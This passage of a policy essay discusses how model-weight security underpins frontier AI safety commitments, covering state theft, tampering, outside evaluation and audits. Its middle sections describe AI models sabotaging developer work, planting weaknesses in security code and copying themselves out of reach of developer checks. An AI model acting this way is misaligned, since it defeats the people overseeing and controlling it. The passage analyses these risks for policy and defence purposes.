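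Automating AI research takes far more computing power than generating dangerous advice, so a shortage of chips can protect a developer's lead over a rival much better than it protects the public from such advice. A shortage of chips offers little protection after a leak, since one group with enough chips can run the model for everyone else.

### Whether a state would guard its copy

A state that steals a model has good reasons to keep it to itself. If it succeeds, the commitments that protect the public from criminals and terrorists mostly survive.

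But the state has to guard its copy for as long as the model is dangerous, at every agency, company and data centre that uses it. Suppose there is a 25% chance that it fails and the model becomes public. Then:

P(public copy) = 1 − 0.95 × (1 − 0.20 × 0.25) ≈ 10%

The chance of a public copy almost doubles from the original 5%, and protection against the public falls from 90% to 86%. In this version of the example, preventing theft by the state also helps protect the public, so a developer cannot ignore state attackers when considering terrorism or crime.

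Commitments aimed at the state itself fail however well it guards its copy.

### Sabotage without a thief

As Anthropic argued in 2025, a model can sabotage its developer's work without any theft. Meta expects weapons and hacking risks to come mainly from people who misuse released models, but thinks loss of control over an AI system is about equally likely in any kind of use, including inside the company. Weight security is not the first assumption behind commitments to prevent loss of control, and a developer that spent its whole safety budget on protecting its weights would do little to reduce that risk.

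Weight security still matters because intruders could alter the weights instead of copying them, training the model to misbehave in ways that the developer's tests miss. Meta and Google therefore aim to prevent tampering as well as theft, and California's law calls for developers to describe how they guard against both. Weight security also matters because a model could copy itself to another system, where its developer's checks would no longer apply.

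Weight security also depends on the checks against sabotage. If a developer lets its models write or review security software, a model that works against the company could add a weakness that it or a human thief could exploit. The developer also needs secure weights to keep its models under control, so the more security work models do, the less sense it makes to put either protection first.

### Security and outside evaluation

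Tighter security can make it harder for outsiders to find out what a model can do. Microsoft's framework allows only outside experts who meet "relevant security standards" to join evaluations. Some can send requests to the model, while others only review tests that Microsoft has run. Tighter security could most restrict researchers who study a model's internal activity or want to retrain it, because they need the weights themselves.

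Most tests of dangerous abilities require only a way to send requests to the model. A developer can let testers use a version that rarely refuses while keeping the weights on its own servers. In *From capability to responsibility* (2026), Microsoft recommends investing in secure evaluation environments and points to Project Glasswing as a way for trusted defenders to examine advanced abilities before a wider release. Testers could also retrain a model in such an environment if the altered weights stayed inside. But they would lose some independence, because the developer would control the machines and might be able to see their methods.

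Secrecy about security measures is harder to reconcile with outside checks, because reviewers need access to a company's internal systems. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic and OpenAI described a substantive process for outsiders to verify that their security was sufficient, and scored each at 25%. A developer could let auditors examine its systems and publish their assessment of its security level without revealing the weaknesses they found.
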